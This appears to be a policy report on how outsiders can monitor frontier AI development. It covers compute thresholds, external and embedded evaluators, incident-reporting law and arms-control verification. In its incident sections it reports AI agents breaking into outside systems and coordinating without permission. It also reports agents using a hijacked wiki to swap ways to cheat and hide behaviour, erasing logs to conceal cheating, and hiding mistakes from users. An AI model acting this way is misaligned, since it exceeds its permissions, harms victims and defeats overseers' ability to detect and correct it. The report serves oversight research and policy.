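Estimates of these gains vary widely. Anson Ho and colleagues found in 2024, using language models from 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. Epoch AI researchers later put the rate at about sixfold. Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the draft treaty, looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and estimated 16- to 60-fold, though he warned that his analysis might contain major mistakes. The table shows how much compute a developer would need in three years to match a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today, if each rate continued.

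| Yearly fall in compute needed | Fall over three years | Compute needed in three years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 27-fold | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| 6-fold | 216-fold | 4.6 × 10²² |
| 16-fold | 4,096-fold | 2.4 × 10²¹ |
| 60-fold | 216,000-fold | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ |

Even at the slowest rate, a company could match today's model without having to notify the EU, and would stay well under the draft treaty's ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. At the 16-fold rate, it would not need approval under the treaty either, and the sixteen H100s that anyone may keep unmonitored could do the training in three and a half days. The last row implies that a single H100 could do it in about a day, which is hard to believe. Scher's data are a weak basis for a three-year forecast because they cover only two years and measure how quickly small models catch up with large ones, which the small models probably do partly by learning from the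 large models' output.

A model can also gain abilities after its main training. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues studied techniques such as better prompts, access to tools and extra training on selected examples. Most of these improved test results more than using five times the training compute would have, and the extra training typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original run. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the EU threshold, could therefore come to perform like one trained with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

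Recent data from Anthropic support the same conclusion. METR found that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (range 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so a monitor who tracked only FLOP would have missed it. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research.

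Defenders of compute thresholds reply that a threshold is meant to trigger scrutiny, not to measure danger. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use it as an easy first filter, then decide what to require after examining the model more closely. The AI Act partly works this way. A company whose model is above the threshold can argue that it is less capable than the law presumes, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough.

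This is a good reason to have a threshold, but a weaker reason to keep it at the same number for years. Even at the slowest rate in the table, the Commission would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds each year to keep catching models at today's level of ability. But the number of models above the threshold is growing, which gives the Commission a reason to raise it. The threshold also helps only if someone can examine the models it catches.

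### Who tests the models now

Most published results come from developers, who usually release a system card with each major model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is typical. OpenAI treats all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as having "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but not in AI self-improvement. OpenAI defined the levels, ran most of the tests and decided the ratings. The two High ratings show that a company will sometimes report a result that obliges it to add safeguards, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the self-improvement rating is right.

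Governments have their own testers, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They can use secret knowledge that private testers lack, for instance about weapons. They have relied mainly on voluntary agreements to test models that a company keeps on its own servers. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that both institutes, then called AI safety institutes, had worked with it and that assessors had received early and final versions of its o3 model. OpenAI includes outside findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", so the company decides what is relevant. The institutes have also published some reports of their own.

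A government can test another country's models without permission if the developer publishes the parameters for anyone to download. CAISI tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek this way in 2025 and concluded that they lagged behind leading American models. Chinese and American companies keep some of their models private, though, and outsiders can test those only through a customer's account, if at all.

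Independent organisations evaluate models on terms they negotiate with each company. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR reports that the staff checked only for confidential information and that the review changed no conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

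METR has also tried to assess whole companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies provided their most capable internal models and data on how they used and monitored those models. These companies, too, decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside testers have usually received a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, since some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and a tester who has only the model can't examine those procedures. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company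 with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun work. OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares four of these arrangements. The details of the two at Anthropic come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Those of the two at OpenAI come from the evaluators' own announcements, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and from Apollo's terms as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

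| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | METR publishes. Anthropic can redact but not veto, and METR can publicly question redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
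| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports. OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay unpublished |

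The last restriction matters because a company's strongest models are often unreleased. Transluce will test at least one unreleased model, but only OpenAI and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will see the results. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so.

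Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, made the same criticism of the whole programme in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

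METR's work at OpenAI will cover the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Goodfire's findings are meant mainly for OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so its role is closer to a contractor's.

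Evaluators differ in whether they take payment from the companies they assess. METR accepts no compensation for risk assessments, though companies give it computing credits and access to models. Transluce is not taking payment for its pilot either. But Anthropic will pay Accenture, the consulting company it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

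### What closer access revealed

The most detailed outside assessment so far began before the embedded programmes. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

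The discrepancy was partly a matter of wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of 2, while the private version called a higher factor plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, so the public statement may have been correct, but "about 2" would have been more informative.

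METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models in mid-July was low, but METR thinks the models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and went further, thinking that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had been crossed. People with the relevant data can disagree about whether a company has crossed its own threshold, which is again a problem of assessability.

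The public can't settle the disagreement. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). His second reason is serious, but the redactions leave readers worse off than the scientist who recalculated a country's coal emissions from published figures, because readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as Anthropic's data.

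METR has shown that it will publish unwelcome findings. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other faults, the report relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse to show much about the overall risk.

### Between a review and an inspection

METR's criticism of the survey is one a climate reviewer might make of an emission factor. Embedded evaluators can go further because they can run tests themselves. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that these evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer, as auditors do in other industries. Apollo will test four of these at OpenAI, including the claim that the company's models have not tried to subvert its controls during internal use.

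Embedded evaluation still falls short of arms control inspection because the evaluator is there by invitation, whereas American inspectors had a treaty right to enter Russian bases. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team and decides on the team's requests for more access, although Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

A company audit is a closer parallel, since the company also chooses and pays its auditor. But the law requires large companies to have their accounts audited, and auditors follow common standards that the client can't renegotiate. The AI companies volunteered to be evaluated, and the terms differ for each evaluator.

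The European Commission's AI Office is more like an inspector, because it can evaluate a model without the developer's consent. It would face the same uncertainty about set-ups and scoring as METR, and it needs people who know how to run the tests. METR already gives the office technical assistance.

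## What can outsiders see of deployment and incidents?

An evaluator can find out what a model can do, but a monitor may also want to know how much people and programs use it and whether it has harmed anyone. Most of this information is in the logs of the company that runs the model. How much outsiders can see depends on the kind of use.

### Four kinds of use

A chatbot's *public users* mostly have accounts, so the company can count them, and sometimes it has to publish the number. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines to report their average monthly users in the EU every six months. OpenAI reported about 120 million for ChatGPT's search function in the six months to September 2025. The number of users is a poor measure of use, though, because one person may ask for a recipe once a month while another has a dozen agents writing software all day.

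Other companies build models into their own products through an *API*, an interface that lets their software send requests to the model. The developer charges by the token, so it keeps exact records of this traffic, but it publishes totals only when it wants to. Monitors could test a declared total against a count of chips. At two operations per parameter for each token, 100 trillion tokens a month from a model with 100 billion parameters would take

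2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹⁴ = 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At 20 per cent utilisation, an H100 performs about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a month, so the company would need about 40,000. If it has set aside 100,000 for answering customers, then either one of the figures is wrong or many of the chips are doing something else. The check would be rough, because companies rarely publish a model's size or its utilisation. It also wouldn't show what customers did with the answers, and the developer itself may know only which business pays the bill.

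Agents running inside a laboratory have no outside customers and generate no bills, so the company's logs may be the only record of them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that when OpenAI searched its own logs in the summer of 2026, the review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Even the company can't read that many closely, and outsiders normally see none of them.

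*Open-weight models* are models whose parameters, or weights, the developer publishes for anyone to download. Nobody can count the copies. Hugging Face, where many developers publish such models, displays download figures, but one person can download a file once and copy it a thousand times, while an automated system may download the same file every hour. The developer also gets no logs from these copies. In July 2026, Hugging Face analysed an attack on its systems by running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, after commercial models had refused to process the attackers' commands. This kept all the data inside the company. An attacker who ran an open-weight model would have the same privacy.

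### What companies have to report

The table shows the main reporting duties in force at the end of 2026, and New York's, which begin on 1 January 2027. SB 53 is the bill that became California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

| Rule | Who reports | What | How fast | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports, and the attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million |
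| New York's RAISE Act | Developers above the same threshold | Much the same incidents | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with "systemic risk", generally those above 10²⁵ FLOP | Serious incidents, such as deaths or disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay" (2 to 15 days under a voluntary code of practice) | The AI Office, which can demand documents and evaluate the model |
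| China's generative AI rules | Providers of public services that could influence opinion | A security assessment and a filing | Before launch | The Cyberspace Administration of China |
| China's cybersecurity incident rules | Network operators in China | Larger cybersecurity incidents | Usually 4 hours, or 1 hour for critical infrastructure | The Cyberspace Administration of China |

China's regulator publishes a list of the services filed with it, so anyone can count them (346 by March 2025). The filing rules exempt companies that develop or use AI without offering it to the public in China, so agents used only inside a laboratory don't appear on the list.

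California requires large developers to send the state a summary of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, by default every three months. The state must also let members of the public report incidents, so it can learn about them from victims even if the developer doesn't report them.

But California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Two of its four categories, theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model, count only if someone dies or is injured. The third is harm from a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Only this last category could plausibly cover the known incidents of 2026, since nobody reported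 deaths or injuries. OpenAI found that models it trained had sometimes tried to erase or alter their logs to hide cheating. The developer is the first to judge whether that raised the risk of catastrophe enough to be reportable.

The EU's code of practice fits better, because it calls for a report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. But the AI Act regulates models that companies put on the European market, and it is less clear how the Act applies to a prototype that never left the laboratory.

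### Who noticed the incidents of 2026

Several AI agents got into other organisations' systems in 2026. These incidents give some indication of how self-reporting works under pressure. The table shows who noticed each one first, as far as is publicly known, and how long the developer took to tell the victim or the public.

| Incident | First to notice | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 7 days after the attack ended |
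| Access to an Australian Medicare portal, 18 June | OpenAI | 84 days |
| Takeover of a German wiki, from May | Apparently OpenAI | About four months |
| Breaches during Anthropic's evaluations, from April | Not clear | At least three months for the earliest |

Hugging Face found the intrusion with its own monitoring software and announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that AI agents had gained access to some internal datasets and credentials. The company didn't know whose agents they were, or whether they ran on a commercial or open-weight model.

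OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert that seemed unrelated. A day later OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. The two companies identified the attacker by comparing their records. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server, so it might eventually have traced the attack on its own. If the attackers had been running a downloaded model on their own computers, no developer would have had matching records.

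In its first account, published on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) credited its security team with discovering the activity internally. That was true of the alert on 19 July, but the company's later technical report lists earlier warnings. In late May, a team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced another alert to a cybersecurity evaluation, and on-call staff advised that it didn't need to stop. After a third alert on 5 July, OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline, then resumed cybersecurity evaluations two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to notice some signs and to act on others.

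According to the technical report, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood how significant the agents' messages were. If a regulator had asked them in early July whether any agents were coordinating without permission, they could have answered no in good faith. OpenAI also found that the automatic review it uses in its products would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. It had not turned that review on for the evaluation, so in this respect it monitored its customers' agents more closely than its own.

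### When the victim doesn't notice

In Australia, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

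The Australian government learned of the breach of its health portal only because OpenAI reported it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, had promised an investigation into why the government's own systems missed the breach. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reported that OpenAI discovered it on 11 August, in the review it had begun after the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI might never have looked without that attack.

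OpenAI took 54 of the 84 days to discover the access and another 30 to tell anyone in Australia. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it waited those 30 days because it wanted to give a detailed account after finishing its investigation. OpenAI accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner. A legal deadline could have shortened only the 30 days, because deadlines like California's start when the company discovers the incident.

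OpenAI had sent the notice to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, where the agency's staff read it almost 36 hours later. They took the portal offline on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard on 19 September, nine days after the email. A fast report is of limited use without an agreed recipient, and the American and Chinese governments would also have to agree on one for their incident channel.

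The German wiki was a disused site for programmers, so its owners were unlikely to notice anything. The researchers Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd found the activity in late August while searching the internet for agents doing things they shouldn't. They counted more than 15,000 edits by agents, which had turned the wiki into a message board where they shared ways of cheating on tasks and hiding their behaviour. About half the agents had chosen user names that suggested a link to OpenAI. Anyone could examine the edits, just as anyone could sample the CFC-11 that drifted to Hawaii.

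OpenAI officials had already known about the wiki for weeks, according to a Reuters investigation carried in NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*. OpenAI acknowledged the incident on 5 September, the day after Reuters published. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI later said it had kept quiet because the activity wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. OpenAI had also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a software repository, only after others made it public. In its statement on the wiki, quoted in LBC's *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards*, OpenAI correctly said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, which also meant that no outsider could show that OpenAI had broken one.

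Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during wrongly configured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. The Indian Express article *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* lists Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, along with OpenAI, among developers that reported incidents months late.

### Incidents without a victim

If an AI agent breaks into an organisation, that organisation has its own logs and a reason to complain, but if a model misleads staff at the company that built it, there may be no trace outside the company. Companies have still reported some cases of this kind. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a model in limited internal use had behaved in unwanted ways that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. thezvi quotes the statement in *openai shares some alignment problems*.

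On 16 September OpenAI published six more cases of AI misbehaviour. In one, an unreleased model had inserted unrelated instructions into 27 summaries of its work. In another, models had written instructions to themselves to hide mistakes from users. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026) reports that the six cases were previously undisclosed and that none had significant consequences. OpenAI would have had little reason to publish them if it wanted to report only what others were about to find.

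Going by the dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI took between 38 and 114 days to publish five of the six cases after discovering them. The cases appeared twelve days after the Reuters story about the wiki, so it is hard to know whether OpenAI would have released them without that pressure. OpenAI cautioned that the six cases were not a complete account and did not show how often such behaviour occurs.

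The cases accompanied a new procedure, set out in OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag an incident, and the company's safety and alignment teams decide whether to publish it. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases have no deadline. The attack on Hugging Face would have been one, and outsiders most need to hear about incidents of that kind.

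If companies and outsiders both kept full lists, monitors could estimate how many incidents everyone had missed. Biologists do this with animals, by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose a company finds 20 incidents in its logs, outsiders independently find 10, and 5 are on both lists. The company found half of the incidents on the outsiders' list (5 of 10), so its own 20 are presumably about half of all the incidents, and the total is about

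20 × 10 ÷ 5 = 40

Together the two lists contain 25 incidents, which leaves about 15 that nobody noticed. The method needs the company's complete list, which no developer has published. It also works only for incidents that outsiders had some chance of finding, so it can't estimate how many took place entirely inside the laboratory.

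## How much disclosure, delay and doubt will the parties accept?

If a developer shared a complete list of its known incidents, it would help outsiders estimate how many no one had detected, but they would also learn where its security is weak. Governments face the same problem in arms control. A country that lets inspectors in to prove it is keeping an agreement may also reveal something that would help a rival attack it.

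### Why both sides may want a deal and still not get one

Arms races are expensive, so two rivals should usually prefer an agreement that preserves the balance of power and saves them both money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rivals seldom reach one because monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring country would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of access does both. Fear of cheating alone doesn't explain why agreements are rare, because a country could dispel that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere.

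A simplified version of their model shows how this can happen. Suppose a country gains *G* if it cheats successfully and loses *L* if inspectors catch it. Cheating doesn't pay if the chance of detection is above

G ÷ (G + L)

If a country would gain three times as much from a successful violation as it would lose from the penalty, the chance of detection has to exceed 75 per cent to deter it. But the access needed for that might also show its rival where to aim missiles, and perhaps the country can safely allow only enough for a 60 per cent chance. The two countries will then reach no agreement, although both would be better off with one.

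In the full model, a deal is always possible if monitoring reveals only whether the parties are complying, however great the temptation to cheat. The model assumes that monitors never raise a false alarm, which is optimistic for AI, since a software error can make an honest developer's training log fail a check. The model also implies that a ban needs closer monitoring than a generous limit, because one hidden weapon matters more when the other side has none. Greene thought bans were easier to verify. Both points can be true, because a single banned item is clear proof of a violation, but inspectors have to be more certain of finding it.

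Iraq is one of their main examples. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them. But he also lived in them, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and was supporting efforts to overthrow him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he had something to hide.

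Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly to hide how dangerously low its stocks of war material were. The great powers did agree to limit battleships, which took years to build, so spies could watch their construction without inspections.

Information that reassures a rival can also help it plan an attack. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that American and Soviet aircraft photograph each other's countries to reduce the fear of a surprise attack, but the Soviet government refused. According to *The politics of verification*, a 1980s study by the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, the photographs would also have given the American air force the accurate targets it lacked for a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union.

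### Technologies that look civilian

How much access inspectors need depends on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* classifies 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely each is used across the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors checking a widely used technology are more likely to see secrets unrelated to the treaty. The table gives examples and the usual result.

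| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles: agreements face few obstacles | Warships and tanks: agreements rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear material: governments accept intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons and satellites: almost no agreements |

They call the combination of many uses and poor visibility a "dead zone", and they expect AI to fall into it. If they are right, efforts to control AI face "insurmountable challenges".

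Their prediction is about AI in general, but negotiators have sometimes avoided such difficulties by narrowing an agreement. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows countries to enrich uranium as long as inspectors can check that none goes into weapons. An agreement on training could ignore most AI software and cover only data centres with thousands of chips, which are fairly easy to recognise. But the same chips may serve a bank and an intelligence agency on the same day. Mark Daley, the Canadian professor who wrote the War on the Rocks article on US–Chinese verification, therefore places large computing clusters somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology.

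### What a count, a log and a test would give away

The table ranks three ways of monitoring AI, starting with the one that would reveal least if monitors had full access.

| Method | What monitors want to know | What else they could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chip count | How many chips a site has | How much computing power the country could mobilise, and where |
| Model test | Whether the model has a certain ability | Its other strengths and weaknesses, and answers that could help to train a rival model |
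| Training log | How much training took place | The developer's methods and data and, if the log includes checkpoints, the model itself |

The ranking can change with the circumstances. A chip count at a well-known commercial site adds little to what satellite images and sales figures already show, but at a secret military site even the address is sensitive. A test through an ordinary customer account reveals much less than one that gives monitors the model's parameters, since monitors could then copy the model. The ranking is also inconvenient for negotiators, because the chip count, which reveals the least, is also the weakest evidence of what the chips have been doing.

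### Ways to reveal less

Engineers and negotiators have several ways to let inspectors check compliance without exposing other secrets. One is *managed access*, which lets the host hide sensitive things as long as inspectors can still answer their question. Under New START, for example, hosts could cover the reentry vehicles during inspections. In a data centre, the owner could cover screens and customers' names while inspectors read serial numbers.

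A developer can keep a tamper-evident log and give monitors only hashes until they ask about a particular entry. For the most sensitive questions, a computer that both sides trust could examine the secret data and return only "yes" or "no". The INF Treaty of the 1980s offers a precedent. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but American officials concluded that they couldn't accept such inspections themselves. The two sides settled on narrower ones, including a sensor at the Soviet missile factory. Coe and Vaynman explain that the sensor showed whether a missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

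Yes-or-no answers can still reveal a lot if monitors may ask many questions. Suppose they know only that a training run used between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP, and may ask whether it used more than any figure they choose. With each answer they can halve the remaining range on a logarithmic scale, so after seven questions they know the total to within about 4 per cent. An agreement would have to fix the threshold in advance and limit the number of questions. If a developer has to certify every large run, the timing of the answers can also show a rival how often it trains a new model.

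In August 2026 Daley raised the broader objection that better analysis also improves spying. A rival learns very little from one monthly report on how many chips are in use. But an AI system that combines years of reports with power consumption, job advertisements and satellite images might work out when a developer starts its big runs and how often its chips fail. The developer also has to consider what a more advanced system could infer from the same data years later.

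He proposes that monitoring systems be *filterable*, meaning that the inspected party can check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that these methods work for a whole agreement against a determined government. A *zero-knowledge proof* can show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. It limits what one exchange reveals, but a rival can still combine the result with other information.

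Better analysis can help an agreement too. According to Coe and Vaynman, negotiations to freeze the superpowers' missile forces failed in 1964 because the two sides couldn't monitor a freeze without inspections. A similar agreement succeeded in 1972 because satellites had improved. Satellites don't need the host's permission, so they reduced the demand for access. AI may make agreements easier if it mainly helps governments interpret what they can already see from outside, but it will make them harder if it mainly helps governments extract secrets from the data they receive under the agreement.

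### Why some treaties inspect and others collect reports

Many environmental treaties have no inspectors even where there are few secrets to protect, so secrecy does not explain all the differences between treaties. Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, attributes the differences to whether the victims of a violation have the same interests as their government, so that it wants to protect them, and whether the victims can easily notice a violation and tell who is responsible.

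If a country secretly builds a nuclear weapon, it threatens other governments, which can't easily see the violation, so they pay for an agency with inspectors. If a country illegally blocks imports, foreign exporters notice at once and complain to their governments, which take the case to the World Trade Organization. Victims of torture also know what happened to them, but their own government is often responsible, so campaigners collect the evidence.

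Environmental violations are harder to pursue. People can't feel the ozone layer thinning, and a fisherman with an empty net doesn't know which country overfished. Governments want cleaner air from their neighbours but don't want to burden their own industries, so they settle for reports, and campaigners such as Greenpeace uncover many of the violations. Parties often failed to file even these reports. Dai cites an American government survey of seven environmental treaties in which only 13 of 57 parties filed any report in 1990. Climate reporting is far more complete today and includes expert review, so treaty bodies can do more than her examples suggest.

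Dai's theory has mixed implications for AI. A secret training run is like a secret bomb, because rival governments would be the victims and couldn't easily detect it, so they should want inspectors. A break-in by an AI agent is closer to a trade violation, since the victim may notice and complain, though Hugging Face could not tell at first whose agents had attacked it. But governments also want their own AI companies to succeed. If the United States would rather put up with weak monitoring of Chinese developers than accept strict monitoring of American ones, it may settle for reports. The theory explains which arrangements governments are likely to choose, and she does not claim that these detect the most violations.

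The number of parties also affects who inspects. In the treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied, an organisation's inspectors carried out the inspections in nearly half of cases under multilateral treaties, compared with 4.9 per cent under bilateral ones. These percentages appear to be shares of inspection arrangements, not of treaties, so treaties with many arrangements count for more.

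A practical reason for the difference is the number of inspection teams required. Two countries that inspect each other need two teams. If each of the Paris Agreement's 194 parties inspected every other, they would need 194 × 193 = 37,442 teams. An AI agreement between the United States and China could rely on their own inspectors, but it would also need the cooperation of other countries that host many chips, and those countries might prefer a neutral organisation.

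*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) uses the same database to score the strength of verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100. The 1991 START treaty scored 58.7 and New START 56.8, while the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, scored 18.8. On average, agreements on more dangerous weapons scored just 14 points higher than the rest. The researchers think political conditions explain the exceptions better than danger does. Washington and Moscow got strong verification because each had the motive and the power to demand it from the other. The scores depend on weights the researchers chose, and both studies came out of a two-day workshop, so their results are preliminary.

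### When a finding comes too late

Monitors also have to detect a violation soon enough for someone to respond. The IAEA sets *timeliness goals* based on how long a country would need to turn each kind of material into parts for a bomb. The table compares these goals with the timescales of climate reporting and AI training.

| What monitors check | When they should know | How long a violation takes |
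|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Within 1 month | Days to weeks |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | Within 3 months | 1 to 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | Within 1 year | 3 to 12 months |
| National greenhouse-gas emissions | About 2 years later, before any review | Years |
| A large AI training run | No agreed goal | Weeks to months |

A climate report due in December 2026 only has to cover emissions through 2024. This delay does limited harm, because a country that emitted too much in 2024 can still cut its emissions in later years.

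Training happens much faster. A cluster of 10,000 H100s can pass the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues in a little over two days, so even monthly visits would be too infrequent to enforce it. Procedure may take up most of a longer run too. Suppose a developer starts a prohibited 60-day run just after a monthly check. The next check detects it on day 30, analysts need two weeks to be sure, and the developer has two weeks to explain. That leaves the other government two days to stop the run.

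After that, the developer can copy the finished model. A model with 170 billion parameters takes up about 340 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on a portable drive. Daley writes that an agreement that detects a run only at this stage provides "information, not a warning". He wants checks to continue during training, a fast procedure for challenges, and penalties that increase in steps, starting for example with extra inspections. But more frequent checks reveal more about the developer's work, so a country that wants less delay has to accept more disclosure.

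Discovering a secret training run late can still be useful, because the developer needs time to test and deploy the model, and the other government can use that time to prepare. The prospect of a penalty may also deter a country that expects to finish its run before anyone notices, but this deterrent is weak if one secret model would give its owner a lasting advantage that no penalty could undo.

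### Three inspections or seven

Someone has to decide how much doubt is acceptable, however good the technology is. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some of the suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year and the American government wanted seven.

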